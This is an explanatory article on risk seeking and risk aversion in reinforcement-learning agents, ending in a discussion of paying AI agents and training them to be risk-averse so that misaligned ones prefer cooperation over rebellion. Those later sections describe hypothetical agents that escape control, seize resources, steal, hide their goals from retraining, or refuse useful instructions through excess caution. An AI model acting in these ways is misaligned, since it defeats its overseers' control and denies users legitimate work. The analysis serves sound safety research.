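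To train deep networks, Nishimori and colleagues let the number of tries take fractional values and add the objective to PPO, a standard learning algorithm. They use shifts in the network's value estimates during training as a stand-in for uncertainty, rather than modeling the agent's beliefs explicitly. On MinAtar, a set of four simplified Atari games, agents with 1.2 and 1.4 tries did best and beat the PPO variants tested, including those with exploration bonuses. On Craftax, a large survival game, the agent with 1.2 tries earned 11.87% of the maximum reward. PPO earned 9.31% without a bonus and between 11.66% and 11.85% with a bonus for varied actions, so the new objective roughly matched the bonus. With 1.4 tries, the score fell to 10.79%. The researchers note that the agents' exploration looked more like random variation than a planned search.

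Best-of-many scoring suits tasks where someone can check every attempt and discard the failures, such as writing a proof. It is the wrong score when every attempt has consequences. The best of 32 shortcut trips is practically always a 10, but there is about a 3% chance that at least one ends in disaster.

### An adversary that looks for crashes

A risk-seeking agent can also help train a cautious one. A driver that rarely crashes in training learns little about crashes, and random disturbances may not cause many. In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019) gave a simulated driver an opponent that takes control of the same car and tries to wreck it. Earlier work had trained adversaries to lower the driver's average reward. This opponent also favours actions with uncertain results.

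Both agents estimate uncertainty with an *ensemble*, a set of networks that make the same prediction. The image from the car passes through shared layers and then into ten separate output branches, or heads. Each head learns from a different random sample of the agent's experience, so the heads tend to disagree where experience is thin. For an action a in state s, the two agents use the values

driver: Q(s, a) − 0.1 × variance of the ten estimates

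adversary: Q(s, a) + 0.1 × variance of the ten estimates

The adversary's Q-values come from the negative of the driver's reward, so it seeks outcomes that are both uncertain and bad for the driver.

This variance measures how much the heads' estimates of an action's average return differ, not how widely the returns vary. If all ten heads had learned that the shortcut averages 8.99, the variance would be zero and the driver would take it. The method discourages actions with uncertain average returns more than actions with known risks, and it relies on a large crash penalty to deter the driver from known crash risks.

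The test took place on an oval track in TORCS, a racing simulator. The driver saw camera images and chose among nine combinations of steering and acceleration. In normal driving its reward at each step was

0.025 v (cos α − |sin α| − 2p/w)

where v is the car's speed, α the angle between its motion and the road, p its distance from the centre of the road and w the road's width. The driver therefore earned most by going fast, straight and near the middle. If the car was stuck or damaged, it received −2.5 instead.

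The driver never learned to earn any reward when the adversary joined at the start, so Pan and colleagues first let it practise alone for 550,000 steps. The adversary then took one action for every ten of the driver's. They compared six agents based on deep Q-learning under three conditions: undisturbed driving, driving with one random action for every ten, and driving against a trained adversary. The table gives the paper's "average best catastrophe reward per episode", where zero would mean no catastrophes.

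| Training | Undisturbed | Random actions | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ensemble | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ensemble, random actions | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Ensemble, random actions, risk term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Ensemble, adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Ensemble, adversary, risk terms | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Dividing by −2.5 gives the average number of penalised steps per run. Against the adversary, the average is 1.6 for the single network and 0.04 for the full method. These figures support the claim that the full method led to far fewer catastrophes, although they are not crash counts, since one run can contain several penalised steps.

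Training with random actions gave little protection against the adversary, even with the risk term. In one recorded run, the adversary steered a car into the wall by repeatedly pushing it the same way, which random actions almost never do. Adding the risk terms to adversarial training cut the penalty from −1.0 to −0.1, but the terms changed both agents at once. No comparison paired a cautious driver with a risk-neutral adversary, so the benefit of a more cautious driver cannot be separated from the benefit of training against a more aggressive adversary.

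The driver also stopped using the variance once training ended, and chose the action with the highest average estimate. The risk terms must therefore have had their effect through the situations the two agents met in training. This is useful if the danger should be confined to the simulator, but the finished driver is no more cautious when its ten heads disagree.

Practising against an adversary also distorts how often failures occur. If an opponent raised the shortcut's failure rate from 0.1% to 1%, the shortcut's average return would fall from 8.99 to −0.1. The agent would learn to refuse the shortcut, even though taking it might be right when nobody is trying to wreck the van.

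### Gambling with capped losses

Suppose an agent has 10 units left, and its run ends when it has none. It can decline a coin flip and keep its 10 units, or accept and either win 30 or lose 100. Counting the full loss, the flip averages −35. But the agent can lose only the 10 units it has, so its own return is either +30 or −10, which averages +10. If this is the last step, an agent that maximises its average return accepts. Capping the agent's losses has the same effect here as giving it a convex utility curve.

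Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study this problem with a *survival bandit*. A bandit is a problem in which the agent repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards. Here each reward R also changes the agent's budget b:

new b = b + max(−b, R)

When the budget reaches zero, the agent can earn nothing more. The value of an action therefore has two parts:

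value = E[max(−b, R)] + E[future value, if the agent survives]

The first part encourages gambling because it ignores any loss beyond the budget, while the second encourages caution because an agent that goes broke gives up its future earnings.

The coin flip shows how the two parts work against each other. With a budget b of up to 100, the capped flip averages (30 − b)/2. If a surviving agent can expect to earn V afterwards whatever its budget, flipping also reduces its expected future earnings by V/2. The agent therefore flips only if V is less than 30 − b. With a budget of 10, it flips if V is less than 20, and with a budget above 30, it never flips.

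Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove more general versions of these results. An agent with a large enough budget chooses the action with the highest average reward, because no likely losing streak can ruin it. An agent with a small budget tends to gamble near the end of a run and to play safe when it has a long future to protect. Their terms for risk describe the actions an agent prefers, not the shape of a utility curve.

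One of the paper's examples is an AI assistant whose user leaves when accumulated satisfaction runs out. A vague answer always adds 1. A moderate answer adds 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise subtracts 20, while a detailed answer adds 10 with probability 0.95 and otherwise subtracts 100. The true averages are 1, 7 and 4.5, so the moderate answer is best. But with one round left and a satisfaction of 10, the assistant can lose at most 10. The averages become 1, 8 and 9, and it gives the detailed answer. With a very long conversation ahead and little satisfaction, it gives vague answers until it has built up more. The switch away from the risky answer comes between 100 and 200 rounds.

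The researchers calculated the best policies exactly for this problem, for a randomly generated one with ten actions, and for a gambling game. In the ten-action problem, agents also exploited the cap in short runs and became overcautious in long ones. In the gambling game, the player starts with 1 and each round either takes a sure 1 or flips a coin to win or lose 10. With three rounds and losses capped, flipping first gives an average final budget of 6.875, versus 6.5 for taking the sure 1 first. But if somebody else has to pay the player's debts, the same gambling policy leaves the two with a combined average of 1.25, while taking the sure 1 every time leaves them with 4.

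They also put the opening choice to five language models. With three rounds, the reasoning models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 flipped the coin when told to think for as long as they needed. They took the sure payment when told to answer quickly, as did two models without extended reasoning. With ten rounds, all five took the sure payment, which is correct. The researchers present this as a qualitative check, and flaws in the written answers are a reason not to treat it as more than that. With ten rounds, for example, Gemini left out the cap in the last round but still made the right choice.

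### Correcting the cap

Penalising the bad outcome more heavily does not work while the cap remains, because for the agent with 10 units, a loss of 100 and a loss of a million both count as 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose rewarding outcomes that can follow the safe action but not the dangerous one. If the two actions have no outcomes in common, a large enough reward always makes the agent choose the safe one.

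In the assistant example, only a vague answer leaves the user neutral. Adding more than 8 to the reward for a neutral user makes the vague answer better than the detailed one in the last round. But the moderate answer is the best of the three, and it can satisfy the user, like the detailed one. If the reward for a satisfied user stays at 10, the assistant will choose the moderate answer over the detailed one only if the reward for a *dissatisfied* user is also positive. The correction can prevent the worst outcome here, but it either makes the assistant less useful or gives it a perverse incentive.

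The other proposal is to make the agent plan further ahead, so that it has more to lose by going broke. The number of extra steps needed is roughly proportional to the value of the agent's future divided by the safe action's advantage in survival probability. If that advantage is small, the horizon must be much longer. But too long a horizon can make an agent with a small budget overcautious.

A designer who controls the simulator can often remove the cap. The run can still end when the budget is gone, as long as the agent receives the whole −100 as its final reward. The flip then averages −35, so the agent refuses it. This works only if the reward includes everything the owner or other people will lose after the run ends, some of which the designer may have to estimate.

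### Gambling to recover losses

Some agents gamble when they are losing even if they bear every loss in full. Prospect theory's value curve is convex for losses, so an agent that treats its starting wealth as the reference point may become more willing to gamble after early losses.

An agent with Tversky and Kahneman's parameter estimates that is 100 below its reference point will accept an even chance of winning 100 and breaking even or losing another 140, although it loses 20 on average by doing so. The same agent refuses that gamble when it is at its reference point.

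Because prospect theory also overweights rare disasters, this agent refuses the original shortcut even after losing 1,000. If a designer copies only the value curve and uses ordinary probabilities, with the disaster penalty at 2,000, the agent refuses the shortcut at the start of a run, as a risk-neutral agent does, but takes it after losing 1,000. Removing a cap on losses cannot correct this behaviour, since there is no cap. The designer has to change the curve, or move the reference point so that the agent no longer treats earlier losses as something to win back.

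### Checking for unwanted risk seeking

A designer can look for a cap on the agent's losses by listing every event that ends a run and comparing what the agent loses with what the owner and other people lose. Budgets that stop at zero, clipped rewards and early termination can all leave part of the harm out of the agent's return. The designer can also apply the test for clipped rewards by multiplying the largest loss. If the return of a failed run barely changes, the agent isn't receiving the loss.

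When a system reports the best of several attempts, the designer should count the failures in all of them, including the discarded ones. If the training objective favours the best outcomes, the final test should use the cautious objective that the designer cares about.

Tests that always begin with a full budget and plenty of time can miss most of this behaviour. A better test starts some runs with the agent already losing, varies its remaining budget and the number of steps left, and offers the same safe and risky actions each time. If the agent gambles only when it has a small budget and few steps left, the likely cause is a cap on its losses. If it also gambles after losses when it has a large budget and many steps left, the designer should examine the utility curve and its reference point.

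## Dangers the agent has not met in training

Penalties, utility curves and CVaR all change how much a bad outcome counts, so they cannot deter an agent that assigns that outcome zero probability, or whose reward is no lower when it occurs. To be cautious about a danger it has never met, the agent needs some way to represent what it does not know.

### What an agent can be uncertain about

Some uncertainty comes from chance in the world. Even an agent that knew the exact odds of disaster on the shortcut could not tell which trips would end badly, and more experience would not help.

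*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge. After 20 trips without a disaster, an agent cannot tell whether the shortcut fails once in a thousand trips or once in fifty. More trips would show which is true, but some of them would end in disaster.

An agent can also be uncertain about the reward. It may know that the shortcut crosses a vegetable garden, but not whether the owner minds. If the written reward leaves gardens out, the agent can't learn this from more trips and needs evidence about what the owner wants.

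The standard way to handle epistemic uncertainty is to average over it. Suppose the agent starts by treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean trips, it gives a disaster on the next trip a probability of 1/(n + 2), which statisticians call Laplace's rule of succession. With 500 clean trips on record, it values the shortcut at

10 − 1010/502 = 7.99

and still takes the safe route. It accepts the shortcut only once the record reaches 504 clean trips.

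This agent is cautious about a disaster it has never seen, but only because the designer told it that a disaster was possible and would carry a penalty of 1000. Its caution also depends heavily on its starting belief. An agent that initially ruled out failure rates above one in a thousand would take the shortcut on its first trip.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) deals with rewards that leave something out. In its main example, a designer expects her robot to cross only grass and dirt on its way to a target, and she writes a reward that works well on both. The robot then meets lava, which the reward does not cover. If it takes the reward literally, it drives straight through. The conference abstract gives another example, in which a reward designed for clean roads makes a car go too fast on snow.

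To address this, they treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants. A candidate for her true reward is a list of weights w, one for each feature of the terrain. The return of a run is the sum of its feature counts, each multiplied by the corresponding weight.

The robot first works out how it would behave in the training environment under the written reward, and records the average feature counts of that behaviour, φ̃. For each candidate w, it then estimates how likely Alice would have been to write this reward if w were what she really wanted. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environments they have in mind:

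P(written reward | w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

A larger β means more trust in Alice's skill as a designer. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Multiplying by the prior probability of w and rescaling gives the robot's belief about the true reward.

There was no lava in training, so the lava count in φ̃ is zero and the weight on lava doesn't affect the calculation. Alice's reward is equally good evidence for a true reward that penalizes lava and for one that gives it zero weight. The robot's belief about lava therefore stays the same as its prior, while its beliefs about grass and dirt become more certain.

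The last step is to plan cautiously. Suppose the prior makes lava equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10 per square. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises its average reward crosses lava whenever that is shorter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging over possible rewards is always equivalent to planning with the average reward, so the robot's uncertainty has no effect on its plan. Their robot instead draws a sample of rewards from its belief and picks the path with the best worst-case reward across the sample, so it treats lava as −10 and goes around it.

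Worst-case planning needs a zero point. If the designer shifts the features so that one of two actions scores 0 under every candidate reward, the robot picks that action unless the other is better under all of them. The zero point therefore determines what the robot does when the candidate rewards rank the actions differently. If the starting state is set to zero, the robot tends to stay where it is. In preliminary tests, setting the average features from training to zero worked best. The robot then defaults to the kind of path it would have taken in training.

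### The lava experiment

The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps added 5% lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted the runs in which the robot touched lava. When each kind of terrain had its own feature, a robot using inverse reward design with worst-case planning reliably avoided lava, while a robot that took its reward function literally drove into it.

The method also helped when a signal was misleading rather than missing. In this version, two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training, but in the test some squares registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The written reward might have relied on either sensor, so the cautious robot went to a target that registered on both.

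A more realistic version of the experiment removed the lava feature. The robot saw only 50 numbers for each square, and the written reward was a linear formula the researchers fitted to samples of grass, dirt and target. Lava produced unusual numbers, and the cautious robot still avoided it. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as grass, dirt or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as target, and the label gave the robot no sign that the square was unfamiliar.

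The robot avoids anything new, good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would also avoid a giant pot of gold. The method also assumes that the true reward is close to some weighted sum of the features. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each square, probably no weighted sum would match what Alice wants. The researchers drew the written rewards at random or set them by hand instead of studying rewards from real designers, so the experiments don't show how well the model of Alice fits such designers, whose mistakes may be systematic.

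### Asking the designer

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the assumption that designers choose rewards that work well in a fixed training environment, but has an agent that is uncertain about its reward ask the designer questions. For each question, the designer picks which of a few candidate rewards produces the best behaviour. The agent chooses the question whose answer it expects to be most informative.

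The designer's answers about one training environment give no information about terrain that is absent from it. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments, then treats all of them as evidence about a single true reward. This made the designer's work easier and led to better behaviour.

In a later variant, each question to the designer covers a batch of environments. On 12-by-12 grids, this variant came close to the best possible performance after about 30 belief updates, compared with about 50 when each question covered a single environment. It needed about 40 when each batch introduced a new kind of terrain. In that test, the reward along the cautious planner's path was about half as uncertain as along an ordinary planner's, but the cautious planner earned less while the true reward was still unclear.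 A program that knew the true reward answered all the questions, so a designer who makes mistakes would probably need more updates.

### Aversion to unknown probabilities

Averaging over epistemic uncertainty has a drawback for safety: an agent that has watched a million shortcut trips and one that is guessing will behave identically if their average estimates match. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, use the economist Frank Knight's distinction between *risk*, where the probabilities are known, and *ambiguity*, where they are not. An *ambiguity-averse* agent keeps several models of the world and values each action by the model that is worst for it:

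value = min over models of E[return under that model]

Suppose an agent has three models, in which the shortcut's failure rate is one in 10,000, one in 1,000 and four in 1,000. The shortcut is then worth 9.90, 8.99 and 5.96 respectively. An agent that uses the average, 8.28, takes the shortcut, but an ambiguity-averse agent uses the minimum, 5.96, and refuses. As evidence comes in, the models move closer together and the minimum approaches the average. This caution therefore fades as the agent learns, unlike the caution from a penalty or from CVaR.

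Whether such caution is rational is debatable. Daniel Ellsberg found in 1961 that people would rather bet on an urn with a known mix of colours than on one with an unknown mix, even when the winning colour changes. No single belief about the unknown urn can justify both choices, so critics call the pattern a mistake. Defenders reply that an agent with no basis for any particular probability should not act on a made-up one. This defence seems stronger for catastrophes, because a made-up probability can be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

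Grau-Moya and colleagues trained agents to be ambiguity-averse, using disagreement among networks as the warning signal. They trained 20 networks separately, from different random starting weights, to choose between two urns of ten marbles. Red marbles gave a reward of −1, white 0 and green +1. Since the networks had learned the same task, their value estimates agreed for familiar urns. For urns with yellow marbles, which did not appear in training, the estimates differed, and they differed more as the number of yellow marbles increased.

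A second agent then learned to act on the average and spread of the 20 estimates. Its training included blue marbles, which the 20 networks had not been trained on. When blue marbles gave a reward of −1, this agent learned to treat disagreement among the estimates as a sign of low reward, and in the test it avoided urns with many yellow marbles. When blue marbles gave a high reward, it sought out yellow marbles. The designer therefore has to decide in advance whether unfamiliar things usually turn out well or badly.

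The method also worked in a small grid world where the agent collected marbles and grey ones appeared only in the test. The risk-averse agent picked up fewer grey marbles than the risk-seeking one. It also picked up slightly fewer of the good green marbles, because avoiding grey ones interfered with collecting green ones.

The same paper produced aversion to known risks by making bad outcomes more common in training. The simulator multiplies the probability of each possible next state by e^(βV) and then rescales the probabilities, where V is the agent's value for the state. When β is negative, states that the agent values less become more likely. In the shortcut example, β = −0.001 makes disasters 2.7 times as common and lowers the shortcut's average return to 7.23, so the agent takes the safe route. In the urn tests, agents with β = −1 mostly chose the urn with a guaranteed payoff, and agents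 with positive β gambled more. But a disaster with zero probability in the simulator still has zero probability after the multiplication, so this training only helps against dangers that the simulator already contains.

### When an ensemble agrees and is wrong

Networks in an ensemble differ in their starting weights and sometimes in their training data. They share everything else, so they can all make the same mistake.

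Suppose ten networks each learn from a different random resample of 1,000 shortcut trips, one of which was a disaster. Each resample has about a 37% chance of leaving the disaster out. Some networks will therefore value the shortcut at 10 and others much lower, and their disagreement is a useful warning. If the 1,000 trips include no disaster, all ten networks value the shortcut at 10, so they don't disagree. An ensemble can help with dangers that are rare in the data, but not with a danger that is missing from the data and looks like ordinary driving.

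The yellow marbles were easy to detect because they looked new. Black ice that the camera cannot distinguish from wet road would go undetected, because every network would receive a familiar image. A shared early stage of processing can cause the same failure. If one classifier labels lava as target and passes the label to all 20 networks, they will all direct the robot there.

Agreement among an ensemble's members is therefore weaker evidence of safety than disagreement is of danger. One way to check an ensemble is to leave a known hazard out of its training data and see whether its members disagree more when the hazard appears. The result applies only to hazards that resemble the one left out.

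### Extrapolating to losses rarer than the data

Sometimes an agent has seen moderate losses but none as bad as the ones the designer fears. *Extreme value theory* uses the moderate losses to estimate how often much larger ones will occur. A common version picks a high threshold, keeps only the losses above it, and fits a standard curve to the excesses:

P(excess greater than y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

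Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape, and a larger ξ makes very large losses more common. Suppose 1% of trips lose more than 100, and the amounts above 100 fit a curve with a σ of 50 and a ξ of 0.2. Under this curve, the chance of a trip losing more than 1,000 is about one in 206,000, even if nobody has seen such a loss.

The estimate is very sensitive to the shape parameter ξ. The chance is about one in 3 million when ξ is 0.1 and about one in 49,000 when ξ is 0.3. The threshold is also hard to choose. A low threshold leaves more losses to fit, but the curve may not describe them well, while a high threshold leaves too few.

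*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) uses this curve to estimate CVaR while training a neural network. An earlier method had to re-estimate the risk separately for every adjustable number in the policy, which is impractical for a large network. The new method computes all the adjustments at once. It chooses the threshold using statistical tests of how well the curve fits, and uses the ordinary estimate of CVaR when no threshold passes.

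They tested it on a financial task. The agent has to trade a share over 63 days to offset what it will owe on an option, a contract that becomes expensive if the share price jumps. Jumps are rare in the simulated market. Two networks learned to reduce the average loss in the worst 0.1% of cases, one with the fitted curve and the other with the ordinary estimate. The table gives their losses on 100,000 ordinary price paths and on 3,000 paths from the 0.1% with the largest option payouts.

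| Loss | Ordinary estimate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Average, ordinary paths | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| 95th percentile, ordinary paths | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Average, extreme paths | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile, extreme paths | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest, extreme paths | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The fitted curve made little difference on ordinary paths but a large difference on extreme ones. The advantage held with 50,000 to 400,000 training paths. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that results on selected extreme paths do not show that overall risk fell by the same amount. Averaged over all paths, the improvement would be less than 0.01.

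The extrapolation assumes that the tail keeps its shape, so that the same process produces moderate and enormous losses. That held in this test because the training and test paths came from the same simulated market. The fitting procedure also keeps ξ below 0.5, so it would underestimate a heavier tail. Even a good fit to the observed losses cannot rule out a different kind of loss further out. The shortcut is an extreme example because it pays either 10 or −1000, so a record without a −1000 contains no moderate losses to extrapolate from. The method therefore suits hazards that vary in severity, such as the speed of an impact, better than all-or-nothing hazards.

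### The cost of exploration

An agent can reduce its epistemic uncertainty by trying things, but some of those trials will end in disaster. Many agents explore by acting at random some of the time. If an agent picks one of the two routes at random on 10% of its trips, it takes the shortcut on at least 5% of all trips, even after it has learned to prefer the safe route. Over 100,000 trips, it takes the shortcut at least 5,000 times and has about five disasters.

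Law (2005), in *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed steering exploration away from danger. Her agent scores the risk of each action by how unpredictable its outcomes are and how low its expected immediate reward is. It then chooses actions at random, favouring those with a high value of

p (1 − risk) + (1 − p) Q

where p sets the weight on safety. The Q-values themselves do not change, so the agent still learns what each action is worth in the long run.

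Law tested this on grids of 20 by 20 squares with a goal and a cliff, where 20% of moves slipped sideways. When the agent knew the probabilities of each move's outcomes from the start, intermediate values of p led to fewer falls and higher scores in training than ordinary exploration. At p = 1, the agent ignored the goal and wandered for around 40,000 steps per run, and about 70% of its runs ended in a fall. When the agent had to learn the probabilities as it went, it learned where the danger was partly by falling, and it needed about twice as many runs to reach the same training score. Its final policy could then be worse than one from ordinary exploration if the cliff was close to its path.

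The risk score also works badly for rare disasters. The shortcut's outcome is almost perfectly predictable, and its average reward is higher than the safe route's. With equal weights on these two parts, the score therefore rates the shortcut as less risky than the safe route. It rates a harmless coin flip as far riskier than the shortcut because the flip's outcome is unpredictable.

Too much caution also causes problems. Law concedes that an agent may learn a poor policy if it avoids large parts of its environment, and that it may starve if a cliff lies between it and its food. She also describes an experiment by Gaskett in which an agent valued every action by its worst outcome. The agent learned to jump off the cliff at once, because it expected to fall eventually and each step before then added a penalty.

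Researchers disagree about when an agent should be cautious. Mihatsch and Neuneier, whose learning rule gives bad surprises more weight than good ones, suggested starting with little caution and adding more later, so that the agent gathers information early. Peter Geibel proposed first finding a policy that keeps as many states as possible safe, then looking for reward within that limit. Delaying caution makes sense in a simulator, but where mistakes do real harm it makes sense to put safety first.

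Prior knowledge is often the easiest protection to provide. Law cites a navigation study in which agents whose basic actions already avoided collisions learned quickly. Agents without such actions needed 2,000 times as many trials to do as well, and hit walls more than 200 times. But the designer has to know about the walls beforehand, so this does not help with dangers that nobody expects.

### Testing for rare failures

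Before release, a designer can run the finished agent many times and count its failures. If the agent fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n runs without a failure, a tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. A thousand clean runs only show that the agent fails less than about once in 333. Showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about three million clean runs, or 300 days of driving for a fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day. If one run fails, the number needed rises to about 4.7 million.

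An agent that fails on average once in a million runs has only a 5% chance of passing this test. An agent ten times safer still has a 26% chance of failing it. But a team that tests 20 versions, each with a failure rate of exactly one in a million, should expect one of them to pass by luck. The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, so three million runs on the same hundred streets in dry weather provide much less evidence than it suggests.

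Accelerated testing concentrates on the conditions in which failures are likely. Suppose black ice covers the shortcut on one trip in 10,000, and nothing else can cause a crash. Then 300 runs on ice without a crash show that the agent crashes on fewer than 1% of icy trips, which means fewer than one crash per million trips overall. A simulator can test many hazards at once by making them all more common, as long as the tester corrects the crash rate for the added hazards. If the simulator puts ice on half of all trips, each crash on ice counts as 1/5,000 of a crash.

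This cuts the number of runs by a factor of 10,000, but it relies on knowledge that the tests do not provide. If ice is ten times as common as assumed, the true bound is ten times as high. If something other than ice can cause a crash, the icy runs give no information about it. Without another argument that dry roads are safe, a tester still needs about three million runs on them. An adversary like the one that trained the simulated racing driver can find failures nobody listed, but it cannot show how often they would happen in normal use.

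### After the environment changes

The 3/n bound applies only to the agent and conditions in the test. Suppose an agent completes three million runs without a failure, which gives a bound of one in a million. Construction in the city then begins to affect one trip in a thousand. If the agent crashes on 1% of those trips, its overall failure rate is at least one in 100,000, ten times the bound from the test.

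If the designer knows that only the building works are new, much of the earlier evidence still holds. To keep the works' contribution to the crash rate below one in a million, the agent must crash on fewer than one in a thousand of the affected trips, which takes about 3,000 crash-free runs to show. A new camera or a retrained network is harder to deal with because either can change the agent's behaviour on every road. Unless the designer can argue that the effect is limited, they must restart the count of crash-free runs from zero.

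## Risk aversion in language-model agents

A language model acts as an agent when it carries out a task by itself, for example by running code or spending money. Its attitude to risk comes from its training text and later training, and nobody usually chooses it. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measures how much average value a model will give up to avoid a gamble. Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of risk neutrality whether the gamble was worth $10 or $10 million. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5% at the smallest stakes and about 15% at the largest, while GPT 5.6 Sol was neutral at the smallest and gave up about 8% at the largest.

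The larger models may be copying people, who also tend to become more cautious as the stakes rise. Their training as assistants may also contribute. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 models and found that training models to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse.

None of this caution is extreme. A model that gives up 15% of expected value would want $8.5 million in exchange for a 50% chance of $20 million, while a recent safety proposal calls for agents that would accept $70 for the same chance.

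### Paying an agent not to rebel

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose that developers pay agents for their work and let them spend the money as they like, subject to safety checks. Developers would also train the agents to be risk-averse about their own resources. The proposal addresses *misaligned* agents, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Such an agent might try to escape human control and seize resources, because it has little to lose if it fails. The pay and training are meant to work together, so that a misaligned agent would prefer modest, reliable pay to a rebellion that might fail.

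They recommend CARA, the exponential curve, and use a coefficient of 0.01 per dollar as their main example. Scaled so that its maximum is 1, the utility of wealth w is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of success. Success brings unlimited wealth, with a utility of 1, and failure leaves the agent with nothing, so rebellion has an average utility of 0.5. The developers offer x dollars for cooperation, but the agent thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will pay. It cooperates if

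0.51 (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which rearranges to

x > 100 ln(0.51/0.01) = 393.18

An offer of $394 is therefore enough. A risk-neutral agent with the same beliefs would demand 98% of everything it could hope to seize.

The $394 is the present value of all the agent's future pay, equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day if the agent discounts future money at 10% a year. For an agent that writes 100 tokens (pieces of words) a second, Thornley and MacAskill estimate that this wage is roughly 0.1% of what leading companies charge for their best models' output. They recommend paying far more, partly in case the estimates are wrong and partly because AI systems may deserve fair treatment.

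For any coefficient k, if p is the agent's probability of being paid and q its probability of a successful rebellion, the offer must exceed

(1/k) ln(p/(p − q))

If p falls from 51% to 50.1%, the necessary offer rises only to about $622, but no offer is enough if q is as high as p.

A much milder curve, with k at 0.000001, would also work, but the necessary offer would rise to about $3.93 million, or a wage of roughly $1,000 a day. Thornley and MacAskill think a very capable agent could easily earn that much. The milder curve would be hard to teach cheaply, however, because on small gambles an agent with this curve is almost indistinguishable from a risk-neutral one. It treats an even chance of $2,001 as equal to a sure $1,000. With k at 0.01, the difference shows in gambles of around $100. The agent values an even chance of $100 at $38, so it prefers a sure $40.

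### Too much caution leads to theft

A steeper curve would make rebellion even less attractive, but it would also make small thefts more attractive. Suppose the agent can steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it, or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. When k is 0.01, stealing has an average utility of 0.09 and cooperating has 0.50, so the agent cooperates. When k is 0.1, stealing has 0.63 and cooperating has 0.51, so it steals. The agent switches from cooperating to stealing when k reaches about 0.07.

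A higher salary would not persuade the overcautious agent, because $394 already gives it almost the maximum possible utility. The developers would have to convince it that its chance of being paid was above 63%. The more risk-averse an agent is, the more the chance of payment matters to it relative to the amount.

### Objections to the proposal

The deal fails if an agent is almost certain that a rebellion would succeed. Thornley and MacAskill concede this for extremely powerful agents, but they expect less powerful ones to come first. These agents would have reason to doubt that a rebellion would succeed, because an apparent opportunity might be a test and monitors might be watching. Developers could pay them to reveal their misalignment or to do safety research. If such an agent were certain of receiving $800, it would rebel only if its chance of success were above 99.97%.

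In online discussion of the proposal, critics replied that cautious agents might wait until a rebellion was nearly certain to succeed. Some argued that agents willing to take long shots could be safer, because a failed takeover would be much more convincing evidence of danger than an agent's confession in exchange for payment. Defenders answered that an attempt would convince no one unless it got far enough to have a real chance of succeeding.

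Another critic expected developers to retrain any model that accepted a deal until it stopped accepting deals. This retraining could favour models that hide their goals. No utility curve can prevent this, because the developers would be making the mistake.

The agent must also believe it will be paid. Developers control nearly everything a model sees, and developers and users make fake offers to models, so a sensible agent would be suspicious of offers. Thornley and MacAskill recommend making real payments from the start, announcing the policy publicly and setting up channels that developers never use for fake offers. A charitable trust could administer the payments, or the law could let AI systems own property. Small payments make the promise easier to believe because they cost the developers little.

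Outsiders might also try to hire the agent. An outsider that the agent trusts less than its developers cannot win by offering more money, because money beyond about $500 adds almost no utility. But the same utility curve lets an outsider that the agent trusts more win with a smaller offer. If the agent thought an outsider had a 60% chance of paying, an offer of $180 would beat the developers' $394.

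Risk-aversion training could also change other parts of the agent's character. Researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it deceptive in unrelated conversations. One explanation is that the model learns to imitate the kind of character who would write such code. Thornley and MacAskill suggest that training on cautious choices could lead the model to imitate a character who is easily satisfied, or one who is timid and full of regret. One critic worried that a timid agent with hidden goals would avoid every risk, including the risk of making a deal.

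Another problem is that the curve limits the value of gains but not the harm of losses. An agent that applied the same curve to human welfare would give up an almost certain gain of any size to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of losing 2,000 units of welfare. Such an agent might refuse useful instructions, or do something drastic to prevent an unlikely disaster. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining CARA with a goal of maximising welfare. They think CARA better suits an agent whose main goal is to follow instructions within fixed limits.

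Even if these problems could be solved, training would have to use small gambles, and the agent's caution would have to carry over to chances to seize enormous wealth. Thornley and MacAskill are cautiously optimistic. A CARA agent's choices do not depend on what it already owns, so a trainer can easily calculate the right answer to any gamble. Training also does not have to produce an exact degree of risk aversion, because many degrees would make deals affordable.

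### From small gambles to enormous ones

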